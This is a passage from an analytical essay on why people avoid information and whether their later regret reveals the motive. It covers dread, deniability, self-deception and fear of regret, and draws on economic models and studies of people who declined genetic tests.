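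Plausible deniability means being able to claim, believably, that one didn't know. Here people want others to believe in their ignorance without finding out that they chose it. Suppose a manager named Clara buys shirts from a suspiciously cheap supplier and tells her staff not to ask why. The supplier uses forced labour. If she had asked, she would have had to switch to another supplier, at a cost of 4 points to her. If she doesn't ask and the truth never becomes public, she loses nothing. If a newspaper exposes the supplier and people believe that she didn't know, she loses 2 points. If her emails show that she avoided asking, she loses 10. Counting only her own interests, her regret at not asking is:

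| What other people find out | Clara's regret |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −4 |
| The supplier used forced labour | −2 |
| The supplier used forced labour, and she chose not to ask | 6 |

Clara might learn the truth about the supplier in all three cases, so the news she avoided can't explain the difference. If she was protecting only her self-image, it shouldn't matter much whether anyone read her emails, because she always knew she had decided not to ask. If she also cares about the workers, she may regret her decision in every case.

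Regret after exposure is weak evidence that Clara wanted deniability, because losing 10 points would upset anyone. A manager who had forgotten to ask might also wish she had if people wrongly accused her of deliberately not asking. How Clara felt before the exposure is more informative. If she knew about the forced labour, was glad she hadn't asked, and began to regret it only when her emails became public, she was probably relying on other people not finding out.

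## What regret follows if people deceive themselves?

Ruth, Elena and Clara could each have truthfully told a close friend why they didn't look, but a self-deceived person can't, because she is wrong about her reason. She may sincerely say that she is too busy for a blood test, or that she is obviously healthy. As long as she believes this, she should see nothing to regret. If she later realizes she deceived herself, she should object to how she made the choice, even if the test would have brought good news.

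### Deceiving yourself with and without meaning to

In his essay *Deception and Division*, Donald Davidson treated self-deception as something people do on purpose. On his account, a person has evidence that an unwelcome claim is probably true, and this thought leads her to do something in order to believe the opposite. Turning her attention away from the evidence can be enough. It is hard to see how anyone could deceive herself while knowing that she is doing it, so Davidson supposed that a mind can keep two conflicting beliefs apart. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* quotes him describing such a mind as "not wholly integrated", though he denied that it contains more than one agent.

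Alfred Mele thinks that ordinary self-deception requires neither an intention to deceive oneself nor a divided mind. In *Real Self-Deception*, Mele (1998) counts a person as self-deceived if her belief is false, her wishes bias how she treats the evidence, this bias causes the belief, and the evidence she has favours the opposite. In one of his examples, a journal has rejected Don's article. Don hopes the referees were wrong and, without planning to fool himself, reads their comments in that spirit and decides that they missed his point. A few weeks later, he rereads everything in a calmer mood and sees that they were right.

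On Davidson's account, Ruth's refusal would be self-deceptive if she knew that her risk was 50% and turned down the test in order to go on thinking it was lower. On Mele's, she could deceive herself without aiming at any belief. He describes a twelve-year-old, Beth, whose father has died. For comfort, she deliberately lingers over photographs of the two of them playing and avoids memories of him leaving her behind to play ball with her brothers. She ends up believing that he loved her more than anyone else. Ruth might likewise refuse the test because thinking about it is unpleasant, and come to believe that she is healthy. Mele also allows that someone can still be self-deceived if she has avoided so much contrary evidence that what she has left supports her belief. This is relevant to refusing a test, which keeps the evidence out altogether.

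Refusing to look is not by itself self-deception on either view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) reports Richard Holton's argument about a person who admits that she ignores certain facts because they would undermine a belief she cherishes. Holton thinks she is wilfully ignorant but not self-deceived, because she makes no mistake about herself. By his standard, Ruth isn't deceiving herself if she says "I couldn't bear a bad result, so I'd rather not know". She is deceiving herself if she is frightened but says, and believes, that she is too busy.

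### When a false belief is worth having

In *Optimal Expectations* (2005), Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker worked out how much optimism is best for a person. The person in their model holds the beliefs that give her the best life on average, judged by the real odds and counting both how she feels while she waits and what happens in the end. She doesn't choose these beliefs consciously, but she acts on them, so optimism makes her happier but also leads her to plan less well.

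We can see how this works by giving Ruth some new numbers. Suppose her dread is now proportional to the risk she believes she faces, reaching 10 points if she is sure she is a carrier. She also prepares for illness to the extent that she expects it, and loses up to 6 points if her plans don't fit what happens, with the loss growing as the square of the mismatch. If her real risk is one half and she believes it is q, her average loss is:

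10q + 6 × [½(1 − q)² + ½q²]

If she is honest with herself, q is one half and she loses 6.5 points. Lowering q to 0.4 reduces her dread by a point and makes her plans worse by only 0.06. Brunnermeier and Parker prove more generally that some optimism always makes people better off, because small mistakes near the best plan hardly matter, while a little extra hope feels better right away.

Ruth does best by deceiving herself completely. If she convinces herself that she is certainly healthy, she feels no dread and loses 3 points on average through bad planning. Taking the test would lose her 5 points on average, all from dread. So she is better off refusing the test and believing she is well than taking it, and better off taking it than refusing it and remaining in honest doubt. Earlier, when Ruth was honest about her odds, dread that rose in proportion to the risk gave her no reason to refuse,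 but self-deception gives her one.

### Hearing yourself say it

*Optimal Expectations* identifies the belief that would suit Ruth best but does not explain how she could come to hold it. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, propose a mechanism. They use the chooser and inner observer of the earlier self-signalling models, and distinguish three levels of belief. Deep belief drives what a person says and does, but she can't inspect it. Stated belief is what she says. Experienced belief is what she concludes, and feels, after hearing herself say it. She chooses her words to maximise:

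total utility = outcome utility + λ × diagnostic utility

Outcome utility is what she gets from the ordinary consequences of her words. Diagnostic utility is how welcome those words are as evidence of what she believes deep down. λ is the weight she gives to diagnostic utility.

The model has two versions. In the first, Ruth takes her own words at face value, so saying "I'm fine" reassures her. In the second, she knows she tends to say comforting things and discounts them, but she may keep saying them anyway. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec illustrate this with a doctoral student who had little to show for about six years of work. The student might not be reassured by saying "I will finish on schedule," but she would completely believe "I will not finish on schedule," so she has to avoid saying it. Ruth might keep announcing that she is healthy for the same reason, without feeling any calmer.

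They tested this on 85 Princeton students. The students first sorted 100 Korean characters, which they couldn't read, by whether each looked more "male" or "female", earning two cents whenever they matched the majority view of an earlier group. They then sorted the characters again in a different order, but this time guessed each one's gender before seeing it. When a character made their guess look wrong, they could admit it or decide that the character looked the way they had guessed. The second choice couldn't improve the guess, and it risked losing the two cents for sorting the character correctly.

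In one group, the three best guessers won a $40 bonus. These students reversed their original judgement to agree with their guess on 23.4% of trials. They reversed a judgement that already agreed with their guess on only 8.6%, a measure of how often they were merely inconsistent. When the bonus went to the best sorters instead, the figures were 18.3% and 11.7%. Students therefore saw what they had guessed more often when they had more reason to want the guess to be right. Their confidence benefited most at moderate levels of self-deception, as we would expect if people who deceive themselves too much stop believing themselves.

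The model also implies that a strong enough wish for good news can stop people from ever admitting a mistake. Suppose a student is sure, deep down, that her guess was wrong. Let c be the value to her of sorting the character correctly, and a the value of a correct guess. If she stands by the guess, she loses c. If she admits the mistake, her felt chance of having been right falls from one half to zero, a loss of λa/2. She therefore stands by the guess if λ, the strength of her wish for good news, is greater than 2c/a. If she knows she would do this whatever she saw, she learns nothing from doing it, and her felt chance stays at one half.

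Mele could accept these results without accepting the model, because the characters were ambiguous and wanting to have guessed right may simply have biased how the students looked at them.

### Before and after she sees through it

Neither model includes regret, so the predictions below extend both models, using Ruth's latest numbers. Suppose she has completely convinced herself that she is healthy. As long as she believes this, she thinks she would have learned nothing from the test, so her regret is zero. If the appointment would have taken even an afternoon, she sincerely endorses skipping it.

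The news then changes her regret as follows, with negative numbers again meaning endorsement:

| | Still deceived | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past feelings count | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Only lasting results count | 0 | 0 | 6 |

If she falls ill, she has lost 6 points through bad planning but escaped 10 points of dread. If she stays well, she has nothing to regret by either standard, because she never worried and her plans were right. By contrast, when she refused out of dread, she regretted years of needless worry after getting good news. If her words had never really convinced her, as in the second version of the self-signalling model, she would have worried for years too and felt the same regret.

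The table compares what looking and not looking would have given Ruth, but it leaves out what she thinks of her own reasoning once she realises that she was never too busy. Galeotti writes in *The Attribution of Responsibility to Self-Deceivers* that people who come out of self-deception usually recognise what was wrong and feel "regret and shame at having fooled" themselves. Galeotti asserts this without testing it. If it is right, though, this kind of regret shouldn't depend on whether the news is good or bad. Ruth could be healthy at fifty-five, realise how frightened she had been at thirty, and think that she had been lucky but had decided badly.

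Someone who openly refused information out of fear might also decide later that she had been a coward, but she wouldn't have to take back anything she had said about her motive. So regret about how a person chose is a sign of self-deception only if she also withdraws her old explanation, for example by saying "I told everyone I was too busy, and it wasn't true."

Ruth is less likely to see through her old explanation if she gets good news, because her health seems to prove her right. She might not see through it after bad news either, since she could accept her diagnosis and still insist that she had been too busy for the test. The prediction therefore applies only to people who do see through their old explanation. Among them, the healthy should criticise how they decided about as much as the ill do.

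### Can any answer count against the theory?

Suppose Ruth says at fifty-five that she doesn't regret refusing the information. Someone who thinks she deceived herself can say she is still doing so. If she bitterly regrets refusing, the same person can say she has stopped deceiving herself. Neither answer supports the theory that she deceived herself if the theory is compatible with both.

People who later say they knew the truth all along may be mistaken. Orlandi (2024), in *Post-Self-Deception Judgements*, discusses Sasha, a woman whose husband gets calls at odd hours, comes home late and receives a flirtatious text message. For months she insists that he is faithful. After he admits to an affair, she leaves him and says that she knew all along. Orlandi argues that this claim may be further self-deception, caused by hindsight bias, which makes past events seem to have been predictable.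 Sasha may therefore sincerely remember knowing something that she did not believe at the time. Orlandi adds that people who think the truth was obvious are less likely to work out where they went wrong, so they may be more likely to deceive themselves again.

Roşu (2023) similarly argues in *Agency After the Fact* that people only later come to think they meant to deceive themselves, as they try to make sense of how they had been reasoning. If so, when an older Ruth says "I was hiding from it", she may be giving the best explanation she can find now rather than reporting a plan she had at thirty.

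The objection is a good one against the theory as people usually state it, but a theory that allows both answers can still predict how often each will occur. Suppose, using invented figures, that 40% of self-deceivers eventually withdraw their old explanation, and that 10% of people who openly avoided the test out of fear wrongly come to think they had deceived themselves. Self-deceivers would then be four times as likely as the other group to withdraw their explanation and only two-thirds as likely not to, so regret would be useful evidence. To find the real figures, however, researchers would first need to know who had deceived themselves, and they couldn't use regret to find out.

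### Signs that don't depend on regret

The best reply to the objection is to identify self-deceivers in some other way before asking how they feel about their choice. One sign is behaviour that conflicts with what a person says she believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ellen, who says she is doing well in biology and doesn't need to look at her test results. She hurries away when her teacher tries to discuss her grades, ignores an email about them, and feels a flash of dread at the thought of reading it. In an example from the philosopher Amélie Rorty, a cancer specialist named Dr Androvna believes she does not have cancer, yet she draws up a detailed will and writes unusually effusive letters that suggest she is about to depart.

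Mele doubts that such behaviour reveals a hidden belief. Androvna may believe that she is well and also think there is a significant chance that she isn't, which would be reason enough to write a will. But a suspicion is enough here, because if Ellen suspects that her grades are bad, then "I don't need to look" isn't the real reason she doesn't look.

The timing of an answer can also conflict with its content. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe a stroke patient who appeared to be unaware of anything on his left. In an experiment, he had to say whether a target was present. When it was on his left, he said no, but much faster than when there was no target. He seems to have noticed it and realised that he needn't search the rest of the display. His brain damage makes him a poor model for people who avoid medical tests, but his case shows that researchers can detect a conflict within a single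 answer, without relying on what the person later thinks of it.

For Ruth, money might serve the same purpose. If she is certain that she is healthy, she has little reason to refuse a clinic's offer of $500 to hear her result. If she turns it down, she is probably less certain than she claims. The clinic could rule out a fear of needles by taking her blood first, as in the herpes experiment. She might still refuse for another reason, such as worry about who else would see the result, so one refusal wouldn't be proof. But researchers could record her refusal at thirty and compare it with what she said at fifty-five.

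### Living as if the test were negative

A person who has convinced herself completely would take the $500, because she acts on her belief even though it contradicts the evidence. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey think they found this kind of self-deception in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (2013), the Huntington's study described earlier. Untested people in that study made decisions such as when to retire as though they had tested negative.

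Oster and colleagues explain this with Brunnermeier and Parker's model, and Ruth's example shows why it fits. If she were honest about her odds, she would make half the preparations for illness. If she refuses the test because optimism is more comfortable, the best belief for her is that she is certainly healthy, so she makes the same plans as someone who has tested negative.

The study also found that people were more likely to take the test as their risk increased. Ruth's numbers don't explain this, because bad planning would hurt her less than dread whatever her risk. Perhaps people find it harder to stay optimistic once symptoms appear.

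If people believed whatever made them feel better, they should show the same bias whenever news is pleasant. In *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, Thaler (2022) tested this in experiments with more than 1,500 people. Participants estimated figures such as the five-year survival rate for children with a certain leukaemia, choosing a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that their estimate was too high or that it was too low. The message came from one of two sources, one always right and the other always wrong, and they had to judge which. Since they had thought both messages equally likely, the one they received should not have changed their view of which source had sent it.

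People rated good news 0.2 percentage points less likely to be true than bad news, which is effectively no difference. The same method did find bias on other subjects, where people rated news 5.3 points more likely to be true if it suited their political party and 8.5 points more likely if it said they had done better than they expected. Thaler concludes that people don't distort evidence just because a belief would make them happier, and that they need some further motive, such as protecting their self-image or persuading others.

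This is a problem for any theory in which comfort alone is enough, but it doesn't overturn the findings about Huntington's disease. Thaler deliberately chose good news about the world and other people, whereas Ruth's belief is about her own body and the rest of her life.

Jan Engelmann and colleagues (2024) tested a more personal threat in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*. Participants were less likely to identify a visual pattern correctly if they knew that it might bring an electric shock, and more ambiguous patterns made this wishful thinking easier. Fear for oneself therefore seems able to distort judgement, even when someone's politics and talents are not in question. Early symptoms are more ambiguous than a 50% inherited risk, so Ruth would find it easier to misjudge whether she had dropped a cup through clumsiness or illness than to misjudge the odds that a genetic counsellor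 had given her.

### Albert Speer's closed eyes

Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, claimed at his Nuremberg trial that he had not known about the mass killings, but admitted that he could and should have known. In a passage of his memoir that Grossman and van der Weele quote, he wrote that he had not asked Hitler or Himmler about the extermination camps, and that he had closed his eyes "from fear of discovering something which might have made me turn from my course".

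Grossman and van der Weele use Speer's case to introduce their theory of self-image. The theory fits, since a man who wanted to think of himself as decent would have had good reason not to ask. But Speer's own words fit steering at least as well, because he says he feared that knowing would change what he did. He may also have dreaded the answer, or wanted to be able to deny that he knew.

Whether he deceived himself depends on what he would have said during the war. If he would have said, and believed, that the camps were Himmler's business and that he was too busy producing weapons, then in his memoir he withdraws a false explanation, as we would expect from someone who has seen through his self-deception. If he would have admitted in private that he preferred not to know, he was wilfully ignorant in Holton's sense, and in the memoir he only repeats what he already knew about himself. He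 could express the same regret in either case.

Speer may also have been lying when he said that he had closed his eyes. In a 1971 letter that became public in 2007, he wrote that he had been present when Himmler announced in October 1943 that all Jews would be killed. If that is true, by then he had very little left to avoid finding out. He also had an obvious reason to lie, since the claim allowed him to express remorse without admitting what he knew.

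## What if fear of regret was the reason for not looking?

The four explanations treat regret as something that comes after the choice, but Ruth could have turned down the test at thirty because she expected to regret taking it more than refusing it. Her later regret would then be a poor clue to her motive, because she would have chosen the option she expected to regret less.

### Comparing the worst regrets

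Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero (2017), in *Cassandra’s Regret*, built a theory on this idea. The title refers to the Trojan princess who foresaw her own murder and could do nothing about it. In their theory, a person imagines each possible answer and asks how much better or worse off she would be for knowing it. For answer j, this difference is v(j). It combines benefits of knowing, such as being able to plan, with harms, such as fear. Not knowing always scores 0, so her anticipated regrets are:

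regret at looking = max(v(j), 0) − v(j)

regret at not looking = max(v(j), 0)

She then finds the largest regret each option could bring and picks the option whose largest regret is smaller. Decision theorists call this rule minimax regret.

In one of their examples, a fifty-year-old could find out whether she will die early, at about the average age, or late. Knowing would be worth −50, 0 or 20 to her, respectively. If she looks, her worst possible regret is 50, because she might learn that she will die early. If she doesn't look, it is only 20, for missing the good news, so she would rather not know.

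The rule ignores how likely each answer is. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero consider this useful, since few newly-weds could reliably estimate their chance of divorce. When two answers are equally likely, the rule always gives the same choice as taking averages, so it doesn't change Ruth's original choice. In the dread example, knowing would leave her 4 points worse off than doubt if she was a carrier and 3 points better off if she wasn't, so she refuses by either method.

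At other odds the two methods can give different answers. When Ruth's risk was only 10%, she lost 1.5 points to doubt, so knowing would have left her 5.5 points worse off after a bad result and 1.5 points better off after a good one. She gains 0.8 points on average by taking the test, but she still refuses it if she wants to avoid the worst regret.

### Who would want to know?

Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero surveyed 1,016 adults in Germany and 1,002 in Spain in person, asking whether they would want to know about ten events. Between 85 and 90% would not want to know about the bad ones, such as when their partner will die or whether a new marriage will end in divorce. Roughly 40 to 70% would not want to know about the pleasant ones. In Germany, 40% would not want to know their child's sex before birth, and 77% would not want a friend to reveal the result of a football match they had recorded.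 Only about 1% of people wanted to know everything.

The survey didn't measure people's values of v, so it couldn't test the rule directly. Instead, Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero looked at caution about money. Someone who takes a sure sum instead of a lottery usually doesn't find out what the lottery would have paid, so she can't regret her choice. If people also avoid information to avoid regret, those who are cautious about money should avoid it more.

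Risk-averse people were slightly more likely to refuse information. People who would accept less than €50 for certain instead of a 50% chance of €100 were on average 4 percentage points more likely to refuse than people who preferred to gamble. People with optional insurance, such as life insurance, were more likely to refuse than people without it in 33 of 40 comparisons. The average differences were about 2 to 4 percentage points.

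Dread could produce the same link. Someone who felt the dread about money that Kőszegi's patients feel about their health would take the sure sum and buy insurance without thinking about regret.

The theory's most surprising prediction is that people avoid information more as the event comes nearer. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero suppose that for a twenty-year-old, learning when she will die is worth −10, 0 or 10, depending on what she learns, so she is indifferent. By fifty, the values are −50, 0 and 20, and she refuses to find out. The prediction depends on their assumption that the worst value grows faster than the best. If the values had become −50, 0 and 50, she would still be indifferent.

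Older people did refuse more often, with 92.3% of those over 50 not wanting to know when their partner will die, compared with 87.3% of those aged 18 to 35. But the survey compared people of different ages at one time, so age itself may explain the difference. In Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero's table, married people were less likely than unmarried people to refuse to learn whether they will divorce (84.0% compared with 87.6%), although they say the results agree with their prediction that married people would be more reluctant.

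### Fathers and paternity tests

The same survey asked men about DNA paternity tests. *Uncertainty about paternity* (Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero, 2024) reports that 4% of fathers in Germany and 4% in Spain said they had ordered one. Men without children were asked to imagine being married with a three-year-old, and 38% of them in Germany and 33% in Spain said they would order a test. Most of these men would not tell their wives.

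Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero see this as further evidence that people avoid information more when regret is close. But they are comparing what fathers had done with what other men said they would do, and people often don't do what they say they will. A father who has never ordered a test may also never have doubted that the child was his, in which case he isn't avoiding anything. They reply that people in the survey thought 10% of German fathers and 20% of Spanish fathers were mistaken about being the biological father, but a man can believe that about other families and still trust his own wife.

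Men with optional insurance were also about 9 points more likely not to want a test. That figure includes both fathers and childless men. If fathers buy more insurance, that could explain part of the difference, though Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero say the results were consistent in both groups.

Most of the answers in both studies are hypothetical, since nobody can look up the date of their death. The main exception is a baby's sex, where parents' real choices seem to match the survey. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero cite a study at a Boston medical centre in which 42% of parents about to have an ultrasound did not want to know. They did not measure in either of their studies whether anyone later regretted not knowing, and they leave the link between anticipated and actual regret to future research.

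Melnyk and Shepperd (2012), in *Avoiding Risk Information About Breast Cancer*, studied something closer to a real decision. Women filled in a health questionnaire and could then learn their lifetime risk of breast cancer. Those who expected more regret from finding out, and less from not finding out, were more likely to refuse. This is what the theory implies, but a woman who is frightened of the result will probably also say that she would regret asking for it, so her answer may just reflect that fear.

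### What people expect to find out

To regret rejecting an option, people usually need to know how it would have turned out. *The use of crying over spilled milk* (Zeelenberg, 1999) describes experiments that used this fact to separate fear of regret from ordinary caution. Participants chose between a safer and a riskier gamble that were about equally attractive. Everyone would learn the result of the gamble they chose. In addition, one group would always learn the result of the safer gamble, and another group would always learn the result of the riskier one.

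According to Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero, 70% of people chose the safer gamble when they would hear its result whichever gamble they chose, while 60% chose the riskier gamble when they would hear the riskier one's result either way. In both groups, most people picked the gamble that would keep them from learning what they had missed. The prizes and odds were the same, so caution alone can't explain the reversal.

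The Dutch Postcode Lottery creates the same problem outside the laboratory. A household's postcode is its ticket number, so people who didn't play can still find out that they would have won. *Consequences of regret aversion in real life* compares this lottery with an ordinary one and extends the earlier findings to real decisions about whether to play.

In *Ignorance is bliss*, Cerrone, Feri and Neary (2023) offered people a choice between £3.50 for certain and a 20% chance of £10. Those who took the £3.50 could then find out what the lottery would have paid them. To avoid finding out, they had to type a password of 20 random characters, and 110 of 757 people (14.5%) did so.

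The answer was useless to them, but it would probably have been good news. They had an 80% chance of hearing that they had gained £3.50 by playing safe, and a 20% chance of hearing that they had missed out on £6.50. Someone who weighed each outcome by its size and probability would have looked. The refusals instead fit a rule of avoiding the worst possible regret, although Cerrone and colleagues do not test that rule.

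Cerrone and colleagues then paired people up, and each could stay ignorant only if their partner also chose to. Among those who had originally avoided the information, 92% of people who expected their partner to stay ignorant chose ignorance again, but 43% of people who expected their partner to look chose to look too. Cerrone and colleagues had predicted this, because people can't avoid regret by refusing information they will learn anyway.

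The switching is good evidence that these people disliked the news, but weaker evidence that they feared regret. Whatever their motive for avoidance, they had little reason to type a password if they were going to hear the answer anyway. Cerrone and colleagues classify everyone who paid to avoid the answer as regret averse, so their experiment can't show how many had another motive. They also acknowledge that it misses people who feared regret but looked out of curiosity.

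Fear of regret can even make people seek information. *Myopic Regret Avoidance* describes experiments with repeated decisions in which people primed to think about regretting outcomes tended to decline feedback and learned the task slowly or not at all. People primed to think about blaming themselves for an unjustified choice did the opposite. But when there was nothing left to learn from the feedback, the self-blame group declined it more often. So if Ruth was afraid she would later think herself careless, that fear might have led her to take the test, since it would have helped her plan.

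### Is fear of regret a separate motive?

One could reply that anticipated regret only summarises the other motives. Ruth expects to regret a bad result because she dreads it, and if she didn't dread it, she would have nothing to regret. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero's theory is open to this reply because v can include almost anything. For pleasant events, it includes lost suspense. They suggest it could also include a smoker's expectation that he would fail to quit even after learning that he will die of lung cancer, which is similar to Elena's worry about self-control.

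In the paternity example, regret seems to add nothing to the explanation. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero say that a man might regret learning that he isn't the father, and might also regret learning that he is, because he has insulted his wife by checking. If knowing would make him worse off either way, he should refuse the test under any sensible method of deciding. And if he refuses, he may never learn the truth, so he would have little to regret.

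The reply is harder to defend for the gambling experiments, where people changed their choices only because of what they would find out about the alternative. It also leaves out that a person who fears regret can choose differently from someone with the same values who takes averages. Martin's worst possible regret was 0.40 if he didn't scan and only 0.10 if he did, so the regret rule would have made him scan. Elena's was 2 points either way, so the rule would have left her indifferent. Both refused only because they also considered how likely each result was.

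So fear of regret could separately influence the choice even when all the values come from dread or self-image. We don't know how often people who avoid information choose this way. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero did not test whether the largest anticipated regret determines the choice, but they suggest researchers could test this by asking people how much regret they would feel after each possible answer.

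### Why low regret is weak evidence

Suppose researchers interview people who refused a test and later stayed well, and find that they have little regret about refusing. This would be weak evidence that they hadn't spent years worrying, and so hadn't refused out of dread, because the people with the most to regret may have taken the test.

In a hypothetical case, three women would each be 4 points worse off if they learned they were carriers, and 1, 3 and 6 points better off, respectively, if they learned they were not. If each avoids her largest possible regret, the first two refuse the test and the third takes it. If all three stay well, the two untested women have an average regret of 2 points, compared with 3.3 if all three had refused. The choices and the average would be the same if the 4 points came from a threat to their self-image or a loss of self-control, so we can learn little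 about their motive from the low average. The women would also make the same choices if they averaged the two outcomes at even odds, but people who think about regret in advance are already considering the interviewer's question when they choose.

People who fear regret may also keep avoiding news after the original choice. A man who turned down a paternity test can avoid talking about family resemblances for the rest of his life. If he says at sixty that he has no regrets, he may have turned down the test because he feared the answer, wanted to think of himself as a trusting husband, or had convinced himself that there was nothing to find out. Zeelenberg says in *Anticipated regret, expected feedback and behavioral decision making* that regret depends largely on knowing how the rejected options turned out, and this man has avoided finding out.

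The regret rule has one implication of its own, which Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero don't draw. If someone refused because of the rule and predicted her feelings correctly, the worst news should make her endorse her refusal more strongly than any other news could make her regret it. Ruth's numbers fit this, but Martin's don't, because his regret after good news is four times the size of his endorsement after bad news. Each of them will get only one kind of news, so to test the implication we would have to compare groups of people with similar values.

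Someone who chose carefully to avoid regret may still feel a lot of it later. Like Ruth, she may stop giving weight to her dread once it has passed, or she may have misjudged how she would feel. Zeelenberg argues that it can be rational to let anticipated regret guide a decision, but only if the person can predict that regret accurately.

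## What do people who avoided information say later, and can it be trusted?

So far, the regrets of Ruth, Martin and the others were inferred from their numbers. Few researchers have asked real people who turned down information whether they later regretted it. The clearest result comes from Australia, where women who did not get a genetic risk score reported more regret than women who did. But the women who did not get their scores still didn't know them when they answered, and some of them had never really refused.

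### Women without a risk score

A polygenic risk score combines the small effects of many common genetic variants into one estimate of a person's risk. Yanes, Meiser and colleagues (2021), in *Breast cancer polygenic risk scores*, offered one to 208 women with a personal or family history of breast cancer; 165 received their score and 43 did not. Yanes told The ASCO Post, a newspaper for cancer doctors, that average regret on the Decision Regret Scale was about 38 out of 100 among the women without a score and 9 among the women with one. More than half of those who got their score had no regret. The women without a score answered twelve months after joining the study.

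The women who avoided their scores had missed something useful. Yanes, Meiser and colleagues (2017), in *Psychosocial and behavioral impact of breast cancer risk assessed by testing*, planned to invite only women with high or low scores, because a middling score would not change medical advice. In earlier research on similar women, the lifetime risk of breast cancer averaged 27% in the high group and 6% in the low group. Australian guidelines recommend extra precautions above 17%. So a woman who considered only the lasting consequences had some reason to wish she had looked.

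An average of 38 is not very high, though. It is about halfway between 25, the score of a woman who is mildly satisfied on every statement, and 50, the score of one who gives only neutral answers. The 43 women could all have been lukewarm about their decision, or 40% could have clearly regretted it, scoring 75 each, while the rest scored about 13.

Some of the 43 may not have decided anything, since one reason they gave was that they couldn't attend the appointment in person. A woman who couldn't get to the clinic has no decision to judge, so she might well choose the neutral answer every time. If a third of the group did so, the other two-thirds would need to average only 32 for the overall average to be 38. Others said that they were happy with their lives, that they already knew about their risk, or that the score couldn't tell them when they would get cancer. Some worried about how they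 would cope emotionally, which is the only one of these reasons that plainly suggests dread.

Among the women who got their scores, the 104 with high scores regretted it more than the 61 with low scores. We would expect this if past feelings count, since their news was worse. But even the women with high scores can't have regretted it much. If all the women answered, and those with low scores had no regret, those with high scores would average only about 14. Women who looked and got bad news therefore had less regret than women who got no news.

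### The missing answer or the refusal?

A British survey suggests that still not knowing can't be the whole reason the 43 women were unhappy. Peter, Hammond and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge, attitudes and decision regret*, studied people who had agreed to genome sequencing in the 100,000 Genomes Project, hoping to explain a rare disease in themselves or a relative. Of the 296 who answered a second survey twelve to eighteen months later, only 77 had received a result and 219 were still waiting. Average regret was about 12 out of 100 and did not differ between the two groups.

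Everyone in this survey had chosen to find out, so it is not direct evidence about refusing. But it shows that such people can go without an answer for more than a year and hardly regret their choice. So the difference in Australia must come at least partly from the refusal itself or from the kind of person who refuses.

We can't easily separate those two, because the Australian women chose their own groups. Peter and colleagues also found that people who initially saw fewer benefits in sequencing, or had more concerns about it, regretted their decision more a year later, whether or not they had a result. The correlations were modest, between about 0.2 and 0.3. But women who decline a risk score presumably start with more doubts than women who accept one, so they might have reported more regret whichever they chose.

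A Dutch study found a difference of this kind before anyone took the test. In *Couple-based expanded carrier screening provided by general practitioners to couples* (Birnie, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2021), doctors offered couples who wanted children a test for 50 serious inherited conditions. Of the 190 couples who joined, 117 took the test and 73 turned down either the counselling or the test that followed it. When they received the offer, people who went untested were already more anxious than those who took the test, by almost 3 points on a scale from 20 to 80. Six months later the gap was almost 7 points.

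Even so, about 90% of all participants were satisfied with their decision. They had less at stake than the Australian women, since a couple's chance of carrying the same condition was about 1 in 150, and the tests found no such couples. Satisfaction also didn't rule out doubt, since 39% of people who had turned down the counselling reported a high level of conflict about their decision at six months, compared with 9% of those who took the test.

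Reported regret may partly reflect anxiety. *Fear of prognosis?*, a study of people with a type of eye cancer, discusses earlier research by Schuermeyer and colleagues on a genetic test that predicts how the cancer will develop. Up to 17% of patients regretted the test three months later. Patients with a bad prognosis were no more likely than others to regret it, but those who were anxious or depressed were more likely to. If anxious people tend to regret whatever they chose, and also tend to decline tests, then people who decline will report more regret even when declining was right for them.

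### Declined tests for fatal diseases

The people whose situation was closest to Ruth's took part in PHAROS, a study that followed 1,001 adults at risk of Huntington's disease between 1999 and 2008. All of them had chosen not to learn whether they carried the mutation. They let the researchers analyse their genes on condition that nobody told them the result, according to Georgetown University Medical Center's *Why Adults at Risk for Huntington’s Disease Choose Not to Learn* (2019). The researchers could therefore have compared later regret among carriers and non-carriers who did not know their results, but they reported why people refused instead. The two main reasons were that there was no effective treatment and that nobody can unlearn a result.

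*The choice not to undergo genetic testing for Huntington disease* notes that only a few participants changed their minds and took the test during the study. This is weak evidence that the others endorsed their choice, since Ruth, in the dread example, came to wish she had taken the test years ago and still refused to take it.

A smaller study, *Genetic Testing in Prion Disease* (Schwartz, Brandel and colleagues, 2019), did ask about regrets. The researchers telephoned 30 people who had visited a Paris clinic because a relative had an inherited prion disease, one of a group of fatal brain diseases. Ten had not taken the test, and six of them agreed to talk. The researchers concluded that not knowing "remained a burden", and five of the six were significantly anxious. But so were seven of the ten interviewees who had tested negative, so we can't attribute all of that anxiety to not knowing.

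Several of the untested people gave reasons we would expect from Kőszegi's model of dread. Two said they would take the test only if there was some hope, such as a trial of a preventive treatment. One mother did not know how she could tell her children about a bad result without ruining their lives.

Another untested person took the telephone call as an opportunity to get tested and did not carry the mutation. If dread had caused the delay, we would expect this person to regret years of needless worry. Schwartz and colleagues do not report whether this person did.

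They also reached only three of the eight people who knew they were carriers. One said it was easier to know before symptoms began, and another had mixed feelings but would do the same again. The third thought he should have remained in doubt. Of the other five, two refused to take part, whereas none of the untested people they reached refused outright. If people with bad news are the least willing to talk about it, surveys will miss many of the people whose judgements would be most informative.

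Good news can be painful too. CancerNetwork's *How People Respond to Gene Testing for Adult Onset Disorders* describes people who reacted badly to learning that they did not have the Huntington's mutation. This was more common among those who had expected to have it, or who had already done something irreversible on that assumption, such as ending a pregnancy. Ruth had saved for a long life, so missing good news did her no lasting harm. But a woman who had ended a pregnancy because she assumed she had the mutation would have good reason to wish she had taken the test sooner, even if she gave her past worry no weight.

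### Unread Stasi files

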